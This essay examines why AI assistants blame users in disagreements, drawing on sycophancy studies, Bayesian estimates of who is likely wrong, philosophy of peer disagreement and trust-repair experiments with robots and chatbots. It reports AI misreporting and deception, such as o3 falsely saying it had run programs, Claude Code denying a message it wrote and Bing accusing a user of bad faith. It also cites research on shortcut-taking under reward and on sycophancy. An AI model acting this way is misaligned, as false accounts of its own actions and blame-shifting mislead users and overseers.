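Models learn to converse largely from human-written text, and people who argue online accuse each other of lying, trolling and failing to read. A model may continue an argument with similar accusations. This would fit Bing's demand for an apology, because each hostile reply made the transcript look more like a quarrel. It would also fit Microsoft's remark that the odd replies came mainly in long sessions.

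The evidence for imitation is indirect. In 2025 Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model on fictional documents claiming that language models have a certain set of biases. They then rewarded it for showing some of those biases, and it began to show the others too. So training a model on descriptions of how AI systems behave can change how it behaves. The experiment didn't test whether models pick up the habit of blaming people from human quarrels.

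### Reward for seeming right

Developers also train assistants by scoring their replies, using human raters or other software. A rater who can't check an answer may give a high score to one that looks correct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that a model sometimes takes a shortcut or pursues the wrong objective while its output still looks correct. In a dispute, a reply that confidently blames the user for a typing error may look more competent than one that says "I don't know why I got that wrong".

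The problem with this explanation is that people don't like being blamed, so if users score the replies, the reward should favour giving in to them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) calls this the widely held account of sycophancy, in which a model trained on human approval learns to earn it. Reward for seeming right would produce blame mainly when the rater is someone other than the user who sees only the transcript and can't tell that the user was right.

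Researchers have measured sycophancy for years, but even its origin is still unsettled. The same paper cites a test in which OpenAI's models showed little or no sycophancy before the later stages of training, and another study that found an internal signal for it very early in the training of an open model. Given this uncertainty, no one can yet rank the causes of blame with much confidence.

### Why tests must count two opposite errors

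A useful test has to count both the correct answers a model abandons and the wrong answers it keeps after a valid correction. If the test counted only abandoned correct answers, a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though it would never accept a valid correction.

Early tests focused on whether models give in when users disagree. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, researchers challenged models' answers and found that the models often abandoned correct ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that models in several older studies gave in on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge.

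Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both kinds of change in four small open models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and then received the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It wrote a reply and gave a final answer. If *a* is the share of questions that the model first gets right, *k* the share of right answers that it drops and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then the challenge changes its accuracy by

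(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Qwen3-4B got 66% of answers right at first. When challenged, it dropped 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. The corrections added 14.7 points to its accuracy and the dropped answers took away 9.0, for a net gain of 5.7 points. A challenge helps whenever initial accuracy (*a*) is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* is the share of right answers dropped. For this model, that threshold is about 76%. A more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix, so the same challenge can lower its accuracy.

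The result depended heavily on how much the model could write before it settled on a final answer. Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when limited to 96 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 43.2% when limited to 1,024. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, never changed an answer when it had to respond at once, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only sycophancy.

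OLMo-2 also shows that tone is a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. When it had room to reply, it opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it dropped only 19.7% of its right answers and corrected 33.7% of its wrong ones.

| Test | What the user said | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ook Lee, Qwen3-4B | "Are you sure?", with no evidence | 13.6% | 43.2% |
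| Ook Lee, OLMo-2 7B | The same | 19.7% | 33.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, four models | A wrong answer, or evidence for the right one | 17% to 74% | 54% to 64% (reference note); 40% to 56% (user's claim) |
| Beigi and colleagues, three models trained against sycophancy | The right answer, tentatively | Not measured | 27% to 47% |

The tests used different questions and models, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. Keeping a wrong answer after "Are you sure?" is also weaker evidence of wrong persistence than keeping it after a user supplies the right answer, because the question alone gives the model no reason to change. When users did supply the right answer, the models trained against sycophancy persisted in more than half of their errors. All of these models have at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial assistants, so their rates may be a poor guide to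 how the assistants most people use behave.

### How often assistants fault their users

No published study appears to have counted how often assistants wrongly blame users in disputes. How often assistants persist in errors is not a substitute measure, because an assistant can repeat a false claim without blaming anyone, as ChatGPT did with "seventeen".

The closest figure for how often assistants blame users is Brianne Lee's count of four excuses about the text or the setup, three of them from DeepSeek V4. Those models also already had the right answers, so they had little left to defend.

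*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* measured whether models fault the user, but only in the user's conflicts with other people. Seven models judged 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models first judged each post as the story of an unnamed narrator, then replied to the same text as if the user had sent it. They withheld much of their criticism when addressing the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical judgements and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%.

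The opposite change was rare. Llama faulted the user in 4.0% of the cases where it had cleared the narrator (one post out of 25), and Claude never did. Adding that the user had recently felt lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by a further 12.9 percentage points on average.

Models are also gentle about factual errors. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The models tended to phrase their disagreement so affirmatively and indirectly that it became ambiguous. A user might not notice that the assistant had disagreed.

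These findings make it unlikely that assistants generally tend to blame the people they talk to, but they don't rule out blame in disputes. The Reddit posters hadn't contradicted anything the model had said, so it had no earlier answer to defend. In the latitude experiment, just seeing such an answer was enough to change a model's behaviour.

When models do assign fault, irrelevant details can affect whom they blame. For *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 conflicts from the same forum and changed only the gender of the people involved. Making the poster a woman lowered the odds that a model would blame the poster by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other party a woman raised those odds by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2. Most verdicts stayed the same, but those that changed consistently favoured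 women.

To measure wrongful blame, researchers would need a sample of disputes where they knew who was right, including many where the user was wrong. They would have to record separately whether the assistant stuck to its claim, whom it blamed and whether it criticised them. Under a single yes-or-no label for "blame", Gemini's friendly suggestion of a mix-up and Bing's demand for an apology would count as the same thing.

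## Who is more likely to be wrong when an assistant and a user disagree?

During a disagreement, neither the assistant nor the user has proof that settles it. The assistant can still use basic probability to estimate who is more likely to be wrong, based on how often each is right about that kind of question. Even an assistant that is right 95% of the time can be the one more likely to be wrong.

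### The odds when two sources disagree

Take a yes-or-no question. Let *a* be the probability that the assistant answers it correctly and *u* the probability that the user does. Assume that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the assistant is right and the user wrong is *a*(1 − *u*), and the chance of the reverse is *u*(1 − *a*). Given a disagreement, the assistant is therefore right with probability

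*a*(1 − *u*) / [*a*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *a*)].

Suppose the question is about general knowledge, with *a* = 0.95 and *u* = 0.80. Out of 1,000 such questions, both would be right on 760 and both wrong on 10, and they would agree on all 770. Only the assistant would be right on 190, and only the user on 40. So the assistant would be right in 190 of the 230 disagreements, or 83%.

Suppose the question is what the user typed or what their phone shows. Users are rarely wrong about that, so let *u* = 0.99 and leave *a* at 0.95. Out of 10,000 questions, the assistant alone would be right on 95 and the user alone on 495, so the assistant would be right in 16% of the disagreements.

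The assistant is equally accurate in both cases, but it should keep its answer in the first and doubt itself in the second. When the two disagree, one of them is wrong, and an assistant that makes five errors in 100 answers is more likely to be wrong than a user who makes one. In general, the assistant is more likely to be right whenever *a* is greater than *u*, but the objection should still lower its confidence. In the general-knowledge case, its confidence should fall from 95% to 83%.

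An accuracy of 95% is realistic for an assistant answering general knowledge questions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 70 factual questions on subjects such as health, law and history, and two AI judges rated about 96% of the first answers correct. The values for users are only illustrations. The formula applies Bayes' rule, which Kumaran and colleagues used as their benchmark for contrary advice.

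### Adjusting the estimate

Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the assistant and the user can disagree and both be wrong. If they never give the same wrong answer, then in the general-knowledge case the assistant is right in 79% of disagreements, the user in 17% and neither in 4%. The last share is larger when both are less accurate. With *a* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.5, it is 29%.

The assistant and the user may also get the same questions wrong, because some questions are hard for everyone. This overlap makes the less reliable side even more likely to be the wrong one when they disagree. If both were right on 78% of the general-knowledge questions instead of 76%, the assistant's chance of being right in a yes-or-no dispute would rise from 83% to 89%.

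A bigger correction is needed because people choose when to object. The 80% figure describes a user who has to answer every question. Real users let most answers pass and object mainly when they have a reason, such as a letter in front of them that contradicts the assistant. If users are right 97% of the time on questions where they have such a reason, the assistant's chance of being right in a disagreement falls from 83% to 37%.

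Alnasser and colleagues, by contrast, sent challenges such as "That's completely false" whether or not the answer was right, so a challenge was no evidence of an error. A factual answer was still about 96% likely to be right after being challenged. A model that ignored all such challenges would do well on factual questions in a test like this but badly with users who object for a reason.

The value of *a* also depends on the kind of question. An assistant may answer 95% of general knowledge questions correctly and still be unreliable about today's date, its own past actions or the letters in a word. Suppose it guesses the year correctly half the time without a clock or a search tool. If the user is right 99% of the time, the assistant would be right in 1% of their disputes about the year.

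Alnasser and colleagues take from research on conversation a distinction between having access to a fact and sounding certain of it. Access is what should decide whom to favour before anyone checks:

| Subject of the dispute | Who is usually better placed | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge from before the training cutoff | The assistant, unless the user is an expert or has a source | A reference work or a search |
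| Today's date and recent events | The user, unless the assistant has a clock or search tool | A search |
| What the user saw, meant or did | The user | Often nothing that the assistant can reach |
| What the user typed | The user, though the assistant can quote what it received | The log, if the software labelled the messages correctly |
| What an agent did on a computer | Whoever can read the record of commands | That record, or the files themselves |
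| Letters in a word, or a sum | Whoever works through it step by step | Counting in the open, or running a program |

Repeating a claim should not change the estimate of who is more likely to be wrong. Bing had no more evidence when it insisted again that the year was 2022 than it had the first time, and a user who objects three times without adding anything new should count as having objected once. Models, however, become overconfident when they see their own earlier answers. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its first answer and gave it no advice, its confidence ended up 21 percentage points too high on average. Its confidence was almost exactly right when they hid the answer.

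A fresh check adds evidence because it could come out either way. Suppose an assistant has a 16% chance of being right when it disputes what a user typed, and it then consults a log that is correct 99% of the time. If the log supports the assistant, its chance of being right returns to 95%, because the log is as reliable as the user and offsets the user's objection. If the log supports the user, the assistant's chance drops to about 0.2%.

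The check has to be independent of the original answer. ChatGPT's repeated counts of the e's in "seventeen" all contained the same error, so the later counts added no evidence. A source that a model recalls from its training isn't an independent check either. When challenged, the models in the study by Alnasser and colleagues offered reasoning in 56% of replies and named a source in 12%, but they couldn't look anything up because they had no search tool.

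### What philosophers say about disagreement

The formula describes a dispute from the outside. But the assistant is one of the two parties, and the reasons behind its answer may also seem to be evidence that the user is wrong. Philosophers have argued for about two decades over whether a person in this position may reuse those reasons to judge who is more likely to be mistaken. They have mostly written about people, but their arguments don't depend on the parties being human.

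Two people are epistemic peers on a question if each is as likely as the other to judge it correctly. When an assistant and a user are peers, *a* equals *u* and the formula gives exactly one half. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues that each peer should accept this figure about themselves, a position he calls the equal weight view.

In Elga's main argument, two friends who are equally good judges watch the finish of a horse race. One becomes confident that horse A won, and the other that horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably stay 70% sure of A, then after many such disagreements that friend could conclude that the other had made most of the mistakes and was the worse judge, without checking a single result. Elga calls this absurd, and it would be absurd even if the first friend were the better judge, because comparing their verdicts gives no evidence of that.

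An assistant that blamed every objection on user confusion would make the same mistake. If it kept a tally, it would count many confused users, with only its own answers as evidence that they were confused.

Despite its name, Elga's equal weight view can give people different weights. Before a disagreement, people can estimate their chance of being right in one of that kind. Elga's general rule is that they should have the same confidence in their answer once they learn of the disagreement. The formula computes this chance, so an assistant that follows Elga would stay 83% confident in the general-knowledge case. The chance also depends on the circumstances. For example, someone who knows that a friend can't think straight in hot weather should be fairly sure that the friend is wrong when they disagree on a hot day. Similarly, when an assistant without a clock disagrees with a user about the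 date, the assistant is more likely to be wrong.

So the rule doesn't require an assistant to give in to everyone, which would be sycophancy. Elga considers a similar worry, that giving weight to other people's views would leave us with no convictions. He replies that we often have independent reasons not to count those who disagree with us as peers.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, supports a similar view with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen holds that each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. He compares the friends to two watches of the same make and age, one showing 4:10 and the other 4:20. The owner of the first watch has as much evidence that it is slow as that the other is fast, and the fact that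 it is their own is no reason to trust it more.

Christensen also describes a case where neither side should split the difference. A friend thinks it fairly likely that Christensen had cereal for breakfast, but Christensen vividly remembers having bacon and eggs. He can keep his belief because he has evidence that the friend lacks. A user looking at their own phone is in the same position when the assistant can't see it.

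### Why "you disagree, so you must be confused" fails

In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen calls the rule behind these verdicts Independence. When people judge how far to trust someone who disagrees with them, they must set aside the reasoning that led them to their own answer. The rule forbids the reply "But since P is true, she's wrong about P", a reply that would let a beginner dismiss any number of experts.

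If an assistant thinks a user is confused only because their answers differ, its conclusion depends on its own answer being right. Gemini reasoned this way in April 2025. It ranked a typing error as the most likely explanation for the user's date because it assumed the year was 2024. Without that assumption, it had no reason to suspect a typing error.

Independence allows an assistant to fault a user for reasons that don't depend on the assistant's own answer. It could point out that the user admitted to guessing, or that they had misread several other figures on the same page, if it had checked those figures. The reasons also have to be good. ChatGPT cited a stray "ADVERTISEMENT" as evidence against a BBC report. That was consistent with Independence, because the word was a fact about the text and not about Venezuela, but it was poor evidence of forgery.

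Christensen argues that a person can sometimes stay confident in their answer without violating Independence. He imagines working out a bill on paper, repeating it on a calculator and getting $43 every time, only for a friend who seems to have been just as careful to announce $45. Most people would suspect that something odd had happened to the friend. Two people using such a reliable method would almost never differ, so the explanation must be something unusual, such as a joke, a lie or confusion. Each person can rule out more of these in their own case than in the other's.

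An assistant knows much less than a person does about its own actions. People usually know whether they have just used a calculator, but o3 told users that it had run programs when it had no tool for running them. A record of a tool's output would give an assistant better grounds for confidence than its own account of what it did.

Elga allows another apparent exception. If one friend gets $28 for a modest dinner and the other gets $280, the first may reasonably dismiss the second answer as absurd, provided that answers they find absurd are usually wrong. This condition fails on recent events for an assistant with an old training cutoff, because a true report of something unexpected will look just as absurd to it as a false one.

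The problem gets worse when several claims are linked. Elga says that Ann needn't treat Beth as a peer on abortion if, in Ann's view, Beth is wrong about most of the related moral questions. Kelly remarks in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that this fits awkwardly with Elga's ban on using disagreements as a reason to stop treating someone as a peer. An assistant with outdated information could easily misuse Elga's argument, because a user who reports one unfamiliar event will often report others, and each will look like another mistake. ChatGPT dismissed a whole presidential speech partly because it described too many momentous events. To judge such a user fairly, an assistant would have to set aside the disputed belief and every other belief that rests on the same old data.

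### Could Kelly's view rescue the accusation?

Kelly, a leading critic of the equal weight view, mainly objects that it ignores the evidence the two parties started with. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a claim to a degree of 0.2. One judges it correctly at 0.2, and the other misjudges it at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, even though one of them had read the evidence correctly. If both had misread it, at 0.7 and 0.9, they would settle on 0.8, and on the equal weight view that would be the reasonable belief for them to hold.

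Under Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently. Someone who correctly recognises what the evidence supports usually has better grounds for confidence than someone who gets it wrong, even if both feel equally sure. This view fits the dispute over the number of e's in "seventeen" well, because both sides could count the letters and a number halfway between their answers could not be right.

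Christensen replies that the equal weight view covers only how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement itself. The original evidence also gave the peer who started at 0.8 a reason to change, which that peer ignored, so the two aren't equally rational when they both reach 0.5. He compares a disagreement to a pill that has an even chance of disrupting the taker's algebra. An onlooker can ignore the pill when solving the problem, but the person who took it should doubt their own solution, even if it is correct. On this account, a user's objection is partly evidence about whether the assistant reasoned correctly, so the assistant shouldn't dismiss the objection by repeating the same reasoning.

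The debate is still open. *More hope for conciliationism* reports that views like Elga's and Christensen's have been received mostly negatively, with critics objecting that they lead to excessive scepticism or require people to ignore evidence. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers new counterexamples to Independence but defends a revised version of the principle.

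Even if Kelly is right, his view doesn't support telling users they must be confused, because it favours whoever has read the evidence correctly, and in the disputes over dates that was the user. His view also applies to people who have the same evidence and have discussed it. When someone doesn't know how the other person reached their view, Kelly recommends treating the two views even-handedly until they learn more. An assistant is in that position when it can't see the user's phone and hasn't asked what it shows.

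Being right wouldn't justify the "must" either. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues, who one after another call it unsound. Kelly holds that even the first colleague's verdict should make the mathematician somewhat less confident. Ignoring it would require certainty that the colleague was mistaken, and Kelly considers that certainty unreasonable even though the colleague was in fact mistaken.

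The more independently others reached their verdicts, the more those verdicts should count. Kelly points out that if two people would always respond to the evidence in the same way, their verdicts together count as one piece of evidence. Agreement from a second assistant trained on much the same text may therefore add little. ChatGPT counted its own earlier reply about New York's mayor as a second opinion, but that reply added no evidence.

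Kelly also admits that dogmatism can feel like recognizing that the other side has a weak case. His view is therefore more useful for judging a dispute afterwards than for guiding an assistant during one. An assistant that follows the rule "keep your answer if you have read the evidence correctly" will also keep a wrong answer when it fails to detect that it misread the evidence, unless an outside check reveals the error.

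At most, then, Kelly's view would let an assistant that has read a contract correctly keep saying that the contract has no termination clause. The contract doesn't show whether the user is confused, because the user may have correctly read a different draft.

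## What happens to trust when a machine blames a person, apologises or denies fault?

An assistant can call a user confused without good grounds, and the user must then decide how far to keep trusting it. Most controlled experiments on this question used scripted robots or on-screen characters. Related research on trust repair examines what someone can say or do to regain trust after a failure. It began with people and has since moved on to robots and chatbots.

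In these experiments, people liked and trusted a machine less when it blamed them than when it blamed itself. It is much less clear whether they also thought it less capable.

### Machines that blame their partners

In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?*, Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010) had people teach a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed poorly, then blamed the person, itself or both of them as a team. People reacted strongly and consistently against the robot that blamed them. They also preferred the robot that blamed itself to the one that blamed the team, even though the latter put only part of the blame on them.

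Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014), in *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction*, gave a robot three personalities, each of which blamed errors on a different party: the user, the robot or the team. They concluded that blame affects trust, but later researchers interpret the early results differently. Van der Hoorn and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that a robot's blame lowers trust in its performance. Buchholz and colleagues report that trust didn't differ significantly between the kinds of blame, and infer that all of them lower it, either because accusations annoy people or because a robot that constantly apologises seems untrustworthy. But comparing three kinds of blame with each other can't by itself show that all three lower trust.

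In Buchholz and colleagues' own experiment, 36 people played the block-placing puzzle in which the character Sam told some players that the defeat was their fault. With the other players, Sam criticised its own moves during the game ("What am I doing?"). At the end it said that it was "somehow responsible for our failure" and that a virus had kept it from concentrating. It then apologised and promised that this would not happen again.

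Players rated the self-blaming Sam at 3.81 out of 5 for trustworthiness and the user-blaming Sam at 2.55. They were also much keener to play with the self-blaming Sam again (4.00 against 2.33). The self-blaming Sam scored slightly higher for competence (3.12 against 2.90), but chance could easily produce that difference.

The researchers also measured trust through a decision about money. Each player received four coins and chose how many to give to Sam, knowing that a coin doubled in value when it changed hands. Players gave a reported average of 3.47 coins to the self-blaming Sam and 2.50 to the other, with a *p*-value between .05 and .10, which is only weak evidence of a difference. Both averages may also be one coin too high. The reported standard deviation of 1.60 is too large for a mean of 3.47 on a scale from zero to four, but possible if the researchers coded the choices from one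 to five.

Players whom Sam had blamed felt more shame, annoyance and indignation, and less camaraderie. They also felt more relief, perhaps because the game and Sam's remarks were over. But the accusation had no detectable effect on whom they held responsible. Across both versions, 19 of the 36 players said they and Sam were equally responsible, and 12 of the other 17 agreed with what Sam had said.

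The experiment can't show that blame caused the gap in trust, because the two versions of Sam also differed in other ways. Only the self-blaming Sam apologised, made a promise and offered an excuse, and it looked sad while the other looked angry. Any of these differences could have made people trust it more. Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a third version in which Sam blamed itself without trying to repair trust.

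Van der Hoorn and colleagues removed most of these differences. In their counting game, a robot called Pepper criticised half the players and told the other half, "I think I am doing a bad job." It didn't apologise or explain. The on-screen scores made the remark correct for half of each group, which gave four combinations with 15 people in each.

In a second round, the team had to judge whether black or white covered more of a picture. Pepper asked for the player's opinion and contradicted it on four of the five pictures. The player then entered the final answer. How often players switched to Pepper's answer was a behavioural measure of trust, alongside the questionnaires.

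The table gives the gap between the two groups of 30 in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. The gap was calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Measure | Gap between self-blaming and user-blaming robot | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 1.15 | below .001 |
| Social trust | 0.76 | .005 |
| Willingness to work together again | 0.67 | .012 |
| Following the robot's answers | 0.48 | .068 |
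| Performance trust | 0.39 | .135 |

The robot that blamed itself did clearly better on the first three measures. Players also tended to follow its answers more often, but that difference was not significant at the usual .05 level, and the difference in performance trust was further from significance.

Whether the blame was correct had no detectable effect of its own on any measure. Almost everyone Pepper criticised responded indignantly, including players who could see from the scores that they had done worse than the robot. When Pepper criticised itself, most players ignored the remark and a few felt sorry for it.

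### What thirty people in each group can miss

The experiment was too small to show that blame damages social trust but not performance trust, or that people don't care whether an accusation is fair.

Researchers usually want a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With *n* people in each of two groups and the usual threshold of .05, the smallest standardised difference that meets this aim is roughly

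2.8 × √(2/*n*).

For 30 people in each group, the formula gives 0.72 and an exact calculation gives 0.74. Either value is a large difference, about the size of the gap in social trust. If blaming people lowered performance trust by half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the drop about half the time.

For performance trust, the 95% confidence interval around the observed gap of 0.39 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so it includes both no difference and a very large one. The gap in social trust between the fair and unfair remarks was only 0.18, but the data are also compatible with a true difference of almost 0.7. To detect a difference of 0.3 reliably, the researchers would have needed about 175 people in each group. The puzzle with Sam had only 36 players in total, enough to reliably detect only differences close to a full standard deviation.

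Other evidence suggests that people do consider a blaming machine less capable. Buchholz and colleagues report that people in the experiment by Groom and colleagues thought the robot less competent when it blamed them. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* describes an online study of 37 people who dealt with AI agents that made errors. Participants found agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from the error than agents that shifted the blame to others. This study was also small, and it combined accepting blame with sounding sincere.

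Van der Hoorn and colleagues suggest that performance trust may have held up in their game because some players believed Pepper had sensors that could count objects or measure the black and white areas. Those players had a reason to rely on the robot whatever it said about them. Whether players followed its answers was also an imperfect measure of trust, because some said they had tried to balance their own answers against the robot's, perhaps taking turns out of politeness.

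Neither the Sam nor the Pepper experiment included a machine that stayed silent about fault, so they can't show whether accusing people lowers trust or accepting fault raises it. The early robot study suggests that both happen, since people preferred a robot that blamed itself to one that blamed the team, and reacted strongly against one that blamed only them. The difference matters for an assistant because it could usually correct an error without blaming anyone.

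### Accepting fault for someone else's mistake

Half of the players who heard Pepper say it was doing a bad job could see on the screen that this was false and that it had done better than they had. They still trusted it about as much as players whose robot really had done worse. Because of self-serving bias, people may welcome a partner who accepts the blame.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues go further and suggest that people liked the robot best when it wrongly blamed itself. They base this on two interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Players seemed to find the robot especially friendly when it wrongly blamed itself (*p* = .056). They also rated it as more humanlike when it wrongly blamed itself or correctly blamed them (*p* = .038).

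This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested six such interactions, one for each measure. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, at least one would still have a p-value below .05 about a quarter of the time. A robot can also seem more humanlike without being better liked.

The interaction also can't separate a liking for undeserved self-blame from a liking for robots that play well. Players who heard false self-blame and players who heard correct criticism saw the same scoreboard, on which the robot had outscored them. The interaction compares these two groups with the other two, whose scoreboard showed the robot doing worse.

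The safer conclusion is that people didn't detectably penalise the robot for a false confession. That is still a problem for anyone who uses people's ratings to judge an assistant's honesty. Sam's explanation about the virus was invented, and it scored 3.81 on a scale that included the words "honest" and "truthful". But Sam's players, unlike Pepper's, had no scoreboard to show them that the explanation was untrue.

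A developer who trained an assistant to maximise such ratings would reward it for accepting fault regardless of the evidence, which is a form of sycophancy. This did no harm in either game, because nobody had to act on the real cause of the defeat. But a user who has sent the wrong draft of a contract needs to know about the mistake. If the assistant says it must have misread the file, the user may feel better about the assistant and upload the same draft again.

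### Apologies and denials

Most research on apologies and denials builds on an experiment that Peter Kim and colleagues published in 2004. Participants played a manager hiring an accountant and watched a recorded interview with a candidate accused of filing a client's taxes wrongly. Some heard that the candidate hadn't known the tax code, a failure of competence, while others heard that the candidate had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. The candidate then either apologised and promised not to do it again, or denied responsibility.

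*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) reports that participants trusted the candidate more after an apology than after a denial when the failure was one of competence, but more after a denial when it was one of integrity. The usual explanation is that people weigh evidence about skill and honesty differently. Solving one hard mathematical problem is good evidence of ability, and a slip in simple addition hardly counts against it. A single act of cheating, however, is strong evidence of dishonesty, and even many honest acts do little to outweigh it, because dishonest people also behave honestly most of the time. An apology for a lack of skill therefore admits something minor and adds a reassuring promise, but an apology for dishonesty confirms the most damaging fact.

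The case for denial has two limits. Kim and colleagues found that when evidence later showed that a denial of dishonesty was false, people trusted the candidate less than if the candidate had apologised. The pattern also doesn't hold in every study. *Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) describes a study in which eBay buyers found a plain apology more believable than a denial for both kinds of failure. In another study, of a privacy breach, an apology worked better than a denial for every type of failure, and under some conditions a denial did worse than no response.

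Sebo and colleagues tested the pattern with 82 people, who each played ten rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. The robot promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's spaceship, but used it in the third round. It immediately presented this as either an accident or a success, and after the round it either apologised or denied having done it.

In the next round, the players could freeze Echo's ship in return. This was a poor strategy, because the alternative power-up earned them about 90 points on average, compared with about 58 for freezing Echo.

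| Echo's first remark | Echo's statement after the round | Players who froze Echo at the first chance |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Apology | 3 of 21 |
| "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" | Denial | 6 of 21 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Apology | 6 of 20 |
| "Yes! You're immobilized!" | Denial | 12 of 20 |

Denials doubled the rate of retaliation overall, from 9 of 41 players to 18 of 41. The urge to retaliate seems to have been brief, since the difference between the accidental and deliberate versions was gone by the players' later power-ups. Many of those who froze the robot said in the questionnaire that they wanted to get back at it.

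After the game, players rated their trust in Echo from 1 to 7. When the robot had presented the freezing as an accident, trust averaged 3.54 after an apology and 2.73 after a denial, in line with the earlier findings about people. When the robot had celebrated, trust was slightly higher after a denial than after an apology, but the difference wasn't significant. The experiment therefore clearly confirms the earlier pattern only for failures of competence, although Zhang counts it as confirming the whole pattern for robots. After deliberate failures, players were twice as likely to take revenge if the robot denied fault than if it apologised, which is the opposite of what the pattern predicts.

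The players also rated how strongly they agreed that the robot had lied to them. After celebrating, Echo told some players, "I promised I wouldn't, and I did." It falsely told others that it hadn't pushed the button. Players who heard the admission agreed more strongly that Echo had lied (an average of 6.50 out of 7) than players who heard the false denial (5.05). Admitting a lie may therefore make a machine look more dishonest than falsely denying it, possibly because the apology reminds people of the broken promise and removes any doubt about it.

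A wrong answer from an assistant would normally count as a failure of competence, for which an apology tends to work better in this research. A dispute can turn it into a failure of integrity. Bing made a factual error when it said the year was 2022, but when it insisted that the user's phone was wrong and that the user was acting in bad faith, it gave the user a reason to doubt its honesty too. The false claim by o3 that it had checked a number with a program raises the same doubt.

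A false denial is also easier to expose in a chat than in a job interview. The participants who played a manager couldn't look up what the accountant had done. When Claude Code denied writing the message that told it to publish a draft, the exchange was still on the user's screen. So for disputes about what an assistant has said or done, the finding that exposed denials backfire is more relevant than the finding that unexposed ones can help.

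### Apologies that name a cause

An apology can also take the blame for a failure or name an outside cause. In a 2006 experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people responded better to apologies that took the blame when the failure was one of competence, and to apologies that named an outside cause when it was one of integrity. Buchholz and colleagues based Sam's apology on the integrity result. They expected players to see the defeat as a failure of integrity, because players in an earlier trial hadn't rated Sam as less competent after losing.

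Machines may not follow the human pattern. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, Kim and Song tested this with 193 people, who played an investment game with advice from an AI agent that sometimes failed. According to the summary in *Who's Sorry Now*, human-like agents restored trust better when they blamed themselves, while machine-like agents did better when they blamed something external.

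A more recent paper, *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, compared apologies by AI with apologies by human experts. The details here come from a summary of the same name by OwnYourAI, a consultancy, so the figures call for more caution than the paper's own would. In two studies, people made estimates with advice from either an AI or a human expert. One task was objective (judging a weight) and the other subjective (scoring attractiveness). After some accurate advice, the adviser made an obvious error, then gave no apology, a bare apology, an apology that cited the adviser's own limits, or one that cited an outside cause.

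The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 60 kilograms, hears 80 and settles on 70 has moved halfway towards the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. After the error and apology, the average weight fell by 0.45 when the adviser was an AI and by 0.34 when it was a human. An apology alone from the AI didn't significantly restore reliance. In the objective task, the AI regained more reliance by citing an outside cause than by citing its own limits, and citing an outside cause also restored more reliance on the AI than on the human expert.

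According to the summary, this is because people assume an AI's competence is fixed. A person who admits to a lack of skill can learn, so the admission suggests they will improve. If people think a program can't learn, the same admission points to a lasting cause and gives them reason to expect the error again. This fits Weiner's account of how people use the stability of a cause to predict what will happen next.

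These studies don't show that an assistant could regain trust by blaming the user. They count any cause outside the machine as "external". In the AI's apology, the external cause was that the data it was given had not included similar images, so the fault lay with whoever had supplied the data. In the robot experiments, the external cause was the person listening, and the robot lost social trust.

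More reliance isn't always better. If an AI misjudges weights because of its own limits but blames missing data, people may go back to following advice that is still unreliable. The summary mentions an argument that blaming a false outside cause might sometimes be acceptable, for example to keep people calm while they use a navigation aid. Kim's results suggest that this is risky in practice, since people can find out that the excuse is false.

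*Who's Sorry Now* is closer to ordinary chatbot use. In it, 162 people read conversations in which a fictional user called Alice had caught a chatbot in an error. The error was a wrong reservation time, an invented citation or career advice that assumed women want to be teachers or nurses. Each time, participants chose between two of three possible apologies: a bare "I'm sorry", an empathic one about the effect on Alice and an explanatory one about the cause.

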